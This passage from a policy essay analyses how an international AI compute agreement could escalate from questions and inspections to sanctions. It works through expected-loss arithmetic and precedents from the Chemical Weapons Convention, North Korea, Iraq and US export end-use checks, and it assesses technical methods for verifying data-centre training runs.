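Parties can change some of these answers by agreement. If a treaty lets its members suspend chip deliveries whenever the verifier reports 60% confidence, they can do so without proof of a breach and without violating an obligation. But the military strikes that Scher and colleagues include among their Protective Actions would need a separate legal basis, such as self-defence or authorisation by the UN Security Council, whatever evidence the AI agreement required.

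Where no treaty requires it to sell chips, a government can already tighten its export controls as it grows more confident that another country has breached a red line. This is the easiest partial penalty to impose lawfully, but it also gives innocent countries the least protection. A country that loses its chip supply over a false suspicion generally has no claim to compensation, because the supplier broke no law.

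## Whether the early steps are cheap

A question or an inspection, unlike a partial penalty, is supposed to burden the suspect very little, and most of the case for a ladder of responses depends on this. In the example used throughout, an inspection counts as a loss of 2, a false sanction as a loss of 50 and a missed breach as a loss of 100. The figure of 2 was invented, and critics can reasonably ask what happens if it is too low.

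### How expensive an inspection can get

Write k for the cost of an inspection. The expected loss from inspecting is then k + 20p + 5(1 − p), or k + 5 + 15p. Inspections help most when p is one third, because doing nothing and sanctioning at once are then equally bad, with an expected loss of 33.3 each. Inspecting at that level of confidence has an expected loss of k + 10, so it is worthwhile only when

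k + 10 < 33.3, which means k < 23.3.

If the loss from an inspection is more than about 23, nearly half the loss from a false sanction, states should never inspect at any level of confidence. Below that, inspections are still useful, but the range of confidence levels that justifies them narrows as the loss from inspecting rises. The last column of the table covers the same 100 suspicious cases as before, for which the best single threshold without inspections led to a total loss of 1,750.

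| Cost of an inspection | Confidence at which to inspect | Total loss in the 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% to 66% | 1,055 |
| 5 | 12% to 62% | 1,265 |
| 10 | 18% to 54% | 1,435 |
| 20 | 29% to 38% | 1,735 |
| 24 | Never | 1,750 |

Inspections would therefore still deliver almost half of their benefit even if the original figure were five times too low. If it were ten times too low, the benefit would almost disappear.

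These totals also add up the burdens on all parties, but a government deciding whether to request an inspection will mostly count its own. If asking would place a heavy burden on the accuser, it may not ask even when the parties as a whole would gain.

### The inspection right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties, each with the right to demand inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance. Article IX of the convention sets out the steps for a state that suspects another of cheating.

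A state that suspects another of a breach can question it directly, and the suspected state must answer within 10 days. The questioning state can also ask through the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, which must pass the question on within 24 hours. The suspected state again has 10 days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the questioning state can ask for more, and the Council may have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the questioning state can request a special session of all the parties.

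The Convention encourages states to try these steps first but does not require it. A party may request a challenge inspection at any time, of any place under another party's control, declared or not. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, and the host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, 31 of 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.

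The host has to let the inspectors establish the relevant facts, but it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay part of the inspection's cost.

According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years since the Convention took effect. Inspectors still train for one every year.

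States often suspected violations. Tucker (2002) points out in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention in the treaty's first five years but never asked for an inspection. Sarin and chlorine were used in Syria after it joined the Convention, and UN-backed investigators attributed several of the attacks to the Syrian armed forces. In 2018, a nerve agent poisoned two people in Salisbury, England. OPCW teams went to both countries, but under arrangements other than a challenge inspection.

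### Why states held back

One possible reason is that making an accusation is politically risky. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, suggests that governments feared excessive political risks in Syria. Trapp advised negotiators of the Convention and later spent 13 years at the OPCW, so his account deserves some weight.

Yet governments quite freely accuse each other of using chemical weapons. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* refers to Russia's "habitual use of prohibited chemicals", which Russia denies. Ukraine has asked the OPCW to create a new body to identify who is responsible for alleged attacks on its territory, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*. Neither government seems to be avoiding a confrontation. If states are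 willing to accuse each other, something about following an accusation with an inspection must be putting them off.

States may fear that inspectors will find nothing. Tucker thought a team was unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled shells, though it might find a revealing pattern of discrepancies. A badly run first inspection could also discredit the whole procedure. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds that this problem grows the longer states leave the right unused, because the first case will attract more attention and people will expect more from it.

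In the data centre example, confidence in a breach is 30% and inspectors would report a clean result 69% of the time. Suppose the embarrassment of a clean result adds 30 to the accusing government's loss. Its expected loss from inspecting then rises from 11.5 to 32.2, which is more than the 30 it expects to lose by doing nothing. At 15% confidence, clean results are more common and there is less to gain from inspecting, so an added loss of just over 7 is enough to deter the government. Fear of failure therefore discourages inspections most when the evidence is weak, which is when a ladder's supporters most want them.

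Tucker also mentions retaliation and the exposure of intelligence. A state that demands to see a rival's chemical plant can expect the rival to demand the same in return. The request may also reveal a source, since the accuser has to explain its suspicion. In Tucker's workshop scenario, the evidence included an intercepted telephone call between two plant managers. A government that handed over the transcript would probably lose the ability to intercept calls on that line.

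A more encouraging explanation is that quieter methods worked. Trapp reports that the OPCW dealt with most early problems through informal contacts and technical help, and avoided the label "non-compliance" where it could. When it became clear that the United States and Russia would miss the final 2012 deadline for destroying their stockpiles, the parties negotiated a response for more than a year and agreed on new reports, visits and a timetable. The word "compliance" appears only twice in their decision, both times in the preamble.

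This explains much of the record, since many states had failed to pass laws or file declarations. It does not explain Syria, where the dispute was about attacks on civilians. In 2013 the Council told OPCW staff to inspect any additional site that a member linked to Syria's weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not block these inspections, but Trapp found that states never used this right to name sites either, so making an inspection harder to stop was evidently not enough to get states to ask for one.

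Instead, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions with the Syrian government's consent. These produced evidence, but the parties had not agreed beforehand on the missions' procedures or standard of proof, and Syria and Russia attacked their findings on those grounds. A substitute for a formal inspection may be easier to arrange, but its results can be difficult to defend later.

In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma, the United States and two allies bombed three Syrian sites. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection first, partly because the choice of one target was questionable. The three governments may have thought they already had enough evidence, but they had a legal right to inspect and took the more severe step without using it.

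The same inspectorate had carried out more than 7,000 inspections by 2019. Almost all were routine visits to declared sites, which the host expected and nobody had to request. This suggests that states are more willing to accept foreign inspectors than to accuse another state by requesting a challenge inspection. The comparison is imperfect, because a challenge inspection can reach places that the host would much rather hide.

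The right to request a challenge inspection could still deter cheating or encourage honest answers to questions even if unused, much as the prospect of a trial encourages settlements. Tucker's report notes the worry that the right would lose this effect unless somebody exercised it. No government has done so in almost three decades, so one planning a violation has little reason to expect a challenge inspection.

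### Questions as ordinary business

Asking questions worked better for the United States and the Soviet Union, which used the treaty commissions described earlier. The regulations of the first, the Standing Consultative Commission of the 1970s, kept its proceedings private unless both sides agreed to publish them. A government could ask about a puzzling activity without first alleging a violation.

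Podvig and Woolf describe a dispute from 2007, when Russia tested the RS-24 missile. It was essentially an existing single-warhead missile fitted with several warheads, which the START treaty did not allow. Russia declared it a new type, although a new type had to look different. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container. This satisfied the letter of the treaty and let both governments avoid a quarrel.

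Critics of graded responses might find that example alarming. The new missile eventually allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have kept, so the two governments had used a low-stakes procedure to excuse something militarily important. Washington had apparently decided not to object. Even so, a private commission makes it easier both to ask a question and to accept a poor answer.

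In an earlier case, the Americans did not accept the Soviet explanation. In the early 1980s they noticed that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not permit one. When they first raised it in the commission in 1983, Soviet officials said that the radar tracked objects in space, but in later meetings they had to concede that it would do this badly. Three members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987, and two years later Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar.

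That took six years and considerable pressure outside the commission, including warnings that the Senate might reject the next treaty. Washington published its accusation within a year, so the questions did not stay private for long. The questions were still useful because the two sides eventually agreed on what the radar could do.

They never reached that point over the cruise missile that ended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States raised the subject through diplomats in 2013, but the treaty's commission did not meet about it until late 2016, and Washington did not publicly name the missile until 2017. It shared its evidence with some NATO allies but not with Russia, perhaps to protect its sources. Asking a question risks little if both governments can already see the object, as they could with a radar the size of a large building. It risks more if the questioner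 can't be precise without revealing how it knows.

A verifier can ask about a declared site's power readings without revealing anything, because the host has the same readings. A question about a hidden cluster may rest on a spy or an intercepted message, and asking it could expose that source. Private commissions therefore look like a low-risk first step for declared sites but a riskier one for undeclared sites.

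### When monitoring becomes a punishment

Other people's reactions can also make an early step damaging. The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses in their controls and have promised to fix them. Formally, these countries are only under "increased monitoring", and the Task Force asks other governments to punish only countries on a separate blacklist.

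Banks and investors read the grey list too. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold estimated how listing affected capital inflows, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Countries with weak institutions are more likely to be listed and less likely to attract investors even without a listing, so Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which of a large set of country characteristics to control for. They found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

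In a $400 billion economy, that would be about $30 billion, for a measure that is officially not a sanction. The estimate could include some effects of problems that investors noticed around the same time. Grey-listing also follows a detailed evaluation that found weaknesses, so it is a later step than a question about an odd power reading. But the effect is large enough that treaty drafters should not assume a step is cheap because its official purpose is monitoring.

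If a verifier announced that an AI company was under investigation, the company's lenders, customers and chip suppliers might react before inspectors arrived. An innocent company might lose customers permanently, even after the inspectors cleared it. Keeping the early steps confidential would avoid much of this harm, but not all of it, because news of an inspection can leak and a publicly traded company may have to tell its investors about anything serious enough to affect its share price.

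One benefit of the market's reaction is that it gives governments a stronger reason to fix whatever put them on the list than a confidential question would. But if the Task Force's list works because it harms the governments on it, it acts as a partial penalty, and the earlier warnings about penalizing innocent parties apply to it.

### What inspectors might take home

Inspections can expose secrets, and this risk is much greater at AI sites than at chemical plants. The British government ran practice challenge inspections at its own facilities for several years, mainly to learn how to protect secrets. According to Tucker, it concluded that a host that prepared carefully could give inspectors some access to even the most sensitive building. Staff could limit where inspectors went and still let them check for chemical weapons.

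A data centre is harder to divide this way. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A chemical inspector can test for a particular substance, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which can require a close look at the software.

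A cluster might run a company's next commercial model, a hospital's research and some work for the army in the same month. To rule out a banned training run, inspectors would have to account for every large job on the cluster, including the lawful ones. The company might have to reveal its training methods, the hospital its patients' data and the army its plans. An innocent host has as much to lose as a guilty one, and possibly more, since its secrets may be the reason it is ahead.

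Stolen information is also easier to use in AI than in chemistry. A rival that learns how a chemical plant works still has to build one, whereas an AI developer that steals a better training method can try it on its own chips the same week. If it copies a finished model, it already has the product.

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. Giving the verifier more access may expose something of strategic value, but limiting that exposure leaves some doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of an agreement can then use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI tools for analysing the data help the verifier catch violators, but they also let it infer more about everything else. Daley draws partly on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to check compliance can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit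 in a war.

If an inspection in the example has a 5% chance of exposing a secret worth 300 to the host, the expected loss from inspecting rises by 15, from 2 to 17. States should then inspect only when confidence is between 26% and 43%. If better procedures reduce the chance of exposure to 1%, the expected loss falls to 5 and the range widens to 12–62%. Work on checking chips without seeing their data may therefore do more for an AI ladder than any change to its voting rules. Daley mentions hardware that could prove cryptographically how a chip was used while keeping the training process secret.

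### More alarms than inspections

Even if one inspection is a small burden, there may be too many of them. Suppose a country has 200 data centres that all obey the rules, and a verifier checks each one's power readings every month. If 1% of those 2,400 yearly checks produce a false alarm, the verifier will have 24 false alarms to investigate each year. The MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so using one for each false alarm would exhaust the limit even though no data centre had broken the rules.

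Checking more often produces more false alarms unless the error rate falls too. Daily checks with the same 1% error rate would produce 730 false alarms a year. If asking for an explanation and records settled 70% of the alarms from monthly checks, only about seven would need a visit, leaving 13 inspections for more serious suspicions.

The verifier also needs inspectors. The OPCW has about 100. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on the most advanced AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred AI inspectors at $1 million each would cost more than the OPCW's annual budget of about $91 million. That is little compared with the price of a large data centre, but international organisations do not usually pay such salaries. They also lose experienced staff. The OPCW normally makes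 inspectors leave after seven years, and it has had to rehire some.

Its funding is even less secure. In November 2026 the OPCW's new head told members that a quarter of the year's budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the organisation may have to pause its work destroying munitions in Syria. The United States and China would probably be the main funders of an AI verifier, and either could weaken it by paying late. A reserve fund that the parties filled before the agreement began would make this harder.

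Small administrative failures can also stop an inspection. By May 2025, 51 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had still not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their countries. An AI agreement with a 24-hour deadline for access should require parties to arrange visas and entry points in advance.

### Visits without an accusation

If requesting an investigation is the hard part, negotiators can try to remove the need for a request. The OPCW (2025) reminded its members in October 2025 that its staff cannot begin an investigation on their own, so a state must first be willing to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want certain anomalies in computing to trigger an inspection automatically. They observe that formal challenges go unused when the violator has a powerful ally.

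An automatic trigger would spare governments the embarrassment of requesting an inspection that finds nothing, and it would make retaliation less likely. But parties would have to agree on the trigger beforehand, and the false alarms in the previous example show how often it might send inspectors to an honest operator, so it should probably lead to a request for records first. It would also miss a hidden site with no meters.

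Routine inspection quotas are a more familiar solution. Under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty signed in 2010, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases without alleging a violation. It makes little sense to retaliate for an inspection when the other side was going to visit anyway. Under the intermediate-range missile treaty, about 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. If the MIRI draft let the United States and China each use some of their 20 inspections without giving a reason or seeking the Council's approval, those visits would be far more likely to happen.

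The verifier could also hide its suspicions among random visits. Suppose it inspects the 24 sites with alarms and another 36 that it picks at random. Someone who hears about one of the 60 visits would see only a 40% chance that an alarm prompted it, so the visit would do much less damage to the host's reputation. Violators that set off no alarm would also face some risk of a visit.

However, random visits reduce only the cost of an accusation. Thirty-six extra inspections would add 72 to the total at the original cost of 2 each, but 612 at a cost of 17 each, which includes the risk to secrets. The random visits should therefore be light, with inspectors counting chips and checking seals but not opening files. The suspicious sites would have to receive the same light visit at first, or the difference would reveal which sites they were.

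## Whether the early steps reveal who is cheating

Even an easy step is a waste of time if states learn nothing from it. In the example used throughout, inspectors detect 80% of breaches and wrongly flag 10% of innocent parties. They might detect far fewer breaches by a well-prepared violator, so it helps to know how far the detection rate can fall before inspections become pointless.

### How weak an inspection can be

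Write d for the detection rate and p for confidence. The visit is a loss of 2, a missed breach a loss of 100 and a false sanction a loss of 50, so inspecting has an expected loss of

2 + 100(1 − d)p + 5(1 − p).

At one third confidence, where inspections help most, the two alternatives both have an expected loss of 33.3, so inspecting is worthwhile only when

38.7 − 33.3d < 33.3, which means d > 0.16.

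The inspection has no value at a detection rate of 16% and does harm at any lower rate. To avoid doing harm, the detection rate has to exceed the false-alarm rate by at least 6 percentage points, which is the visit's cost of 2 divided by 33.3. If the risk to the host's secrets raises the cost to 17, as in the earlier AI example, the gap has to be 51 points, and inspectors have to detect more than 61% of breaches. Intrusive steps therefore need to be far more informative than mild ones.

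The table starts from 30% confidence, the same level as for the data centre with three weeks of unexplained power use. The last column applies to any site.

| Detection rate | Confidence after a positive result | Confidence after a clean result | Confidence at which to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 9% | 8% to 66% |
| 50% | 68% | 19% | 13% to 45% |
| 30% | 56% | 25% | 20% to 37% |
| 16% | 41% | 29% | Never |

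A clean result from a weak inspection is little evidence of compliance. A government that wants to close the case can still announce that inspectors found nothing, and few people will ask how likely the inspectors were to find a breach if there was one.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from building nuclear weapons, in 1985. Its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance, took effect only in April 1992. The following month it declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium. It said it had extracted the plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

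Inspectors in North Korea took samples of the plutonium and the radioactive waste from the same plant. If both came from one operation, their compositions should have matched each other and the fuel's history. IAEA director general Hans Blix compared the mismatched samples to gloves from different pairs in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The waste suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared, and the plutonium suggested that there was waste inspectors had not seen, so there had probably been several operations.

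This was strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, but it didn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and several kilograms are enough for a bomb. The waste could have helped to settle the amount. Blix said that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium.

The IAEA then tried to see where the waste might be. It started with questions and informal visits, which Blix thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a special inspection. A special inspection lets the IAEA seek access beyond its usual inspections if a country's explanations are inadequate, and the agency had never used one at an undeclared site. After weeks of refusals, Blix formally demanded a special inspection of two sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military. It also objected that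 the IAEA had relied on information from another country, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

| Step | Result | Effect on confidence that North Korea had undeclared plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, from mid-1992 | Plutonium and waste did not match the declaration | Large rise, but no estimate of the amount |
| Visit to one suspected site, September 1992 | Nothing nuclear | Fall, for that site only |
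| Visit to another, September 1992 | A one-storey building holding military equipment | Little change |
| Satellite images | A hidden lower floor in that building; a third site disappearing under earth and new trees | Further rise |
| Questions and meetings, to February 1993 | Minor discrepancies resolved, major ones not | Small rise, because an honest mistake became less likely |
| Demand for a special inspection, February 1993 | Refusal | Some rise, and proof of a failure to cooperate |

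On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, the IAEA's board found that North Korea had broken its inspection agreement by refusing access, and reported it to the Security Council. The board's only statement about the plutonium was that the IAEA could not verify that none had gone to weapons.

Critics of ladders say the steps produced a quarrel about access and a threat to leave the treaty, while the amount of plutonium remained unknown. I find the supporters' reading more convincing on the narrower question of whether the steps revealed cheating. Sampling exposed a false declaration within months, and the later steps made it very hard to believe that the declaration was a clerical error. They also cleared one site, so the inspectors were evidently willing to drop a suspicion.

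However, North Korea could refuse the most informative step. In June 1993 it suspended its withdrawal a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, WISE International reported, but it still did not open the two sites. In May 1994, as North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel, Blix warned that within days the IAEA would lose its chance to set aside the rods that could reveal the reactor's history, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). About a decade after North Korea's original declaration, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* on the country's removal of monitoring equipment noted that inspectors still could not confirm the declaration.

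### Clean results in Iraq

In Iraq the inspections mostly found nothing, and the governments that had pressed for them went to war anyway. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and inspectors returned that month after four years away. Blix, who now led a separate UN commission, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA looked for a nuclear programme. In sixteen weeks, Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites.

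The inspectors found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq began to destroy the missiles on their orders. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later.

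How far confidence should have fallen depends on how likely inspectors were to find weapons if Iraq had them. Suppose a government began 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, and the whole series of inspections had a 5% chance of a false alarm. If inspectors had a 60% chance of finding real stockpiles, failure to find any should have lowered confidence to 79%. If they had a 90% chance, it should have fallen to 49%. Even someone who thought Iraq hid weapons so well that inspectors had only a 20% chance should have lowered their confidence slightly, to 88%.

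Nobody can logically expect an inspection to raise their confidence in a suspect's guilt whatever it finds. In the 60% case, finding weapons would have raised confidence from 90% to 99%, while finding none lowered it to 79%. Weighted by how likely each result was, the two average 90%. A government is no longer using inspections as a test if it treats a discovery as proof of guilt and a clean result as proof of skilful hiding.

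The inspections also tested the intelligence behind the accusation. IAEA experts concluded that aluminium tubes, which American officials had linked to uranium enrichment, were probably meant for rockets. When inspectors find that some of an agency's claims are wrong, the claims they cannot check deserve less trust too. In 2004 Lord Butler's committee, which reviewed the intelligence for the British government, said it was surprised that nobody had reassessed it in early 2003 as the negative results accumulated. Also in 2004, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that the country had had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

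Even so, a careful reader of the evidence in March 2003 could have remained suspicious. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, and it could not fully account for the anthrax and nerve agent it had made. The US and British governments placed the burden of proof on Iraq, so they counted these gaps as a breach, even though missing records are weak evidence of hidden weapons.

Other reasons for war had little to do with what inspectors found. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and a large invasion force was already waiting in the region. After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders also regarded a missed threat as intolerable. If a missed breach counts as a loss of 1,000 rather than 100, the threshold for severe action in the simple formula falls to just below 5%. A few months of clean inspections would not have lowered a government's confidence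 that there was a breach from 90% to that level.

A ladder of responses therefore also needs a rule for stepping down, such as Wald's rule that enough clean results close a case. An AI agreement could require an accusing government to name, before the inspection starts, a result that would lead it to withdraw the accusation, since a government that could not name one would be admitting that it had already decided.

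### Sixty days to let inspectors in

The US Commerce Department has an unusually clear policy for cases where inspectors cannot get in. Officials from its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, visit foreign companies to check that they are genuine and are using American goods as promised. These visits, called end-use checks, often need the host government's help.

In October 2022 the department set two deadlines, according to JD Supra. If officials could not carry out a check within 60 days of requesting it, the department would begin adding the company to its Unverified List. If the host government's lack of cooperation had prevented the check, the department would begin adding the company to the much harsher Entity List after another 60 days.

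A company on the Unverified List loses access to exemptions from export licences, and its suppliers face extra paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022) explains that this list is for cases where the Commerce Department may not know enough to use the Entity List. Adding a company to the Entity List normally requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", much like the standard for a police stop in *Terry v. Ohio*. Companies on the Entity List need licences that the department often refuses. The 2022 rule also made a host government's sustained obstruction a ground for putting a company on the Entity List, even if the company could do nothing about it.

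The first results came in December 2022, when the department moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List after 60 days or more of blocked checks and removed 26 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after successful ones, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). Passing a check cleared the organisations on only one question, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) shows that one of the 26, a maker of chip equipment, was added to the Entity List at the same time for reasons unrelated to blocked checks. Another 27 Chinese organisations came off the Unverified List the following August, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes Chinese Companies, Others From Unverified List* (2023) reported.

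The deadlines seem to have improved access to China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 62 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in fiscal year 2023. China also lifted its strict pandemic controls that winter, so the deadlines may not explain the whole increase.

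The department knew how to respond when a company refused a check, but it did not always carry out its checks or act on the results. Of 642 such checks in the five years to 2024, the auditors found 99 still open in its records, and officials had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not added the companies to an internal watch list until the audit. Even in the busiest year, officials checked only about one shipment in 8,000.

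In August 2026, the regulations still allowed the department to add a company to the Entity List over its government's obstruction, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The department could also let a company blocked by its own government prove itself in another way. But *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found no additions to the list between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. It reports that the department paused export-control actions affecting China after Trump and Xi met in October 2025. A company that failed a check in those months had much less reason to fear the second deadline.

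### What a refusal means

Refusing an inspection is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty hosts refuse more often than innocent ones. Suppose confidence that a host is cheating is 30%, and 90% of guilty hosts would refuse. If only 10% of innocent hosts would refuse, a refusal raises confidence to 79%. If 60% of innocent hosts would refuse, it raises confidence only to 39%. If a government turns away every inspector, its refusal at a particular site leaves confidence at 30%.

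The export checks show that a blocked visit can be a misleading sign of cheating. The October 2022 rule placed 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List. At least 11 of them, including several universities, were among the 26 that officials had verified by mid-December. One successful check does not prove that an organisation never misused anything, but the earlier failure to verify these 11 had little to do with any wrongdoing that officials could find. The Russian listings are even weaker evidence about individual companies, because the Russian government would not cooperate. The department justified those listings by the risk it could not rule out, which is a reason to stop selling to a company but not evidence that it cheated.

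Refusal was stronger evidence of cheating in North Korea's case because it was selective. Inspectors had visited many installations, but the government refused access to the two places where the missing waste might be. The IAEA had also offered arrangements to protect military secrets. An offer like this removes an innocent party's best reason to refuse, which makes a later refusal more suspicious. North Korea still had another possible motive for refusing, since the United States and South Korea were about to hold a large military exercise.

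Sometimes a suspect evades inspectors to hide weakness. Saddam Hussein told American interrogators after his capture that he had worried about looking vulnerable to Iran, so his earlier evasions protected a bluff as much as a weapons programme. An AI developer might similarly refuse an inspection because its latest model is worse than its rivals believe.

An innocent AI company has good reason not to show foreign officials its training code, but much less reason to withhold its chip count or the dates its jobs ran. Verifiers should therefore ask for the least revealing evidence first, and treat a refusal to provide it as more serious than a refusal to provide more revealing evidence. Presuming that a party that refuses is guilty, as Baker and colleagues suggest, is fair only if the party could comply without revealing much else.

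The penalty for refusing an inspection also matters. If there is no penalty, innocent hosts will refuse out of habit, and a refusal will reveal little about who is cheating. A modest penalty gives innocent hosts a reason to let inspectors in, so those who still refuse are more likely to be hiding something serious.

### Follow-up checks for AI

In the data centre example, suppose the host says its engineers forgot to declare a commercial job. A verifier would need to know whether that job ran and whether it accounts for all the extra power.

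To check that a declared job was real, the verifier could pick random parts of it from the host's records and rerun them on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the job was probably real. To check for undeclared jobs, it could add up the computation that every declared job needed and compare this with the total estimated from power readings. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Neither check would show whether the host owns another cluster elsewhere. Finding one would depend mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

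The accounting has to be quite precise. A site with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can do about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in three weeks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴, so an error of 14% in the accounts would be as large as the biggest run the treaty allows. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 1.4% would be that large.

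The table summarises what Baker and colleagues expect from each kind of check, on the basis of published research and 18 expert interviews.

| Check | What it could reveal | Main limit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip did | Both sides must trust the chip's design, and older chips may need replacing | Basic versions common; unsolved problems for verification |
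| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether it fits the declared job | The strongest versions need new hardware | Needs research and testing |
| Power sensors plus repeated calculations | Whether declared jobs were real and account for all the computing | Needs trusted clusters and better predictions of each job's power use | Needs research and testing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any kind of breach | Depends on what staff know and are willing to say | Could start soon |
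| National intelligence | Hidden sites as well as declared ones | Hard for other countries to check | In use for other purposes |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every practical problem they identified, but they do not expect the technical checks to work reliably against a determined state without substantial progress. In late November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, in which Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They judge that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements the US and China could both accept will still take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

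Until the technical checks mature, most evidence would come from people, and a report would raise suspicion more than silence would lower it. Suppose a whistleblower programme exposes 30% of banned runs and produces a false report at 1% of innocent sites. If confidence in a breach starts at 30%, a report would raise it to 93%, while silence would lower it only to 23%. Such a programme could justify a severe response in a few cases, but it would rarely clear an innocent host. The host would need the technical checks for that, so honest developers have their own reasons to want them built.

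Even a conclusive check would show only that a model stayed below the computation limit, not that it was safe. That result should close the case about the limit. If the model was still worrying, the parties would have to deal with it under another rule.

Nobody yet knows the detection rate of any of these checks in a real dispute. States could start to measure it before signing anything by having a trusted team run test jobs, some of which break a mock rule, and asking inspectors to identify the violations. With 50 rule-breaking jobs, a measured detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful check from one near the 16% limit. However, a government hiding a real project would probably be harder to catch than engineers in an exercise.

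## Whether there is time to climb the ladder

An accurate inspection does not help if the result comes after the damage. The calculations so far have treated inspections as instantaneous, so that sanctions after a positive result always prevent the harm.

Let d now stand for the chance that a real breach does its irreversible harm before the inspectors report. (It stood for the detection rate earlier, which stays at 80% here.) Without any delay, inspecting had an expected loss of 7 + 15p. Now, in a share d of the breaches that inspectors detect, they are too late and the full loss of 100 occurs anyway. That adds 0.8 × 100 × d × p, or 80pd, so the expected loss from inspecting becomes

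7 + 15p + 80pd.

If d is 0.5, the loss from inspecting is 7 + 55p. Inspecting is then better than doing nothing when p is above 7/45, or about 16%, and better than immediate sanctions when p is below 43/105, or about 41%. If d is 0.8, the loss is 7 + 79p and the two limits become 7/21 and 43/129. Both equal one third, so there is no range of p in which inspecting is the best choice, and states are left to choose between sanctions and doing nothing.

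| Chance that the harm comes first | Confidence at which to inspect | Expected loss from inspecting at 30% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% to 66% | 11.5 |
| 0.25 | 11% to 51% | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 16% to 41% | 23.5 |
| 0.65 | 21% to 37% | 27.1 |
| 0.8 | Never | 30.7 |

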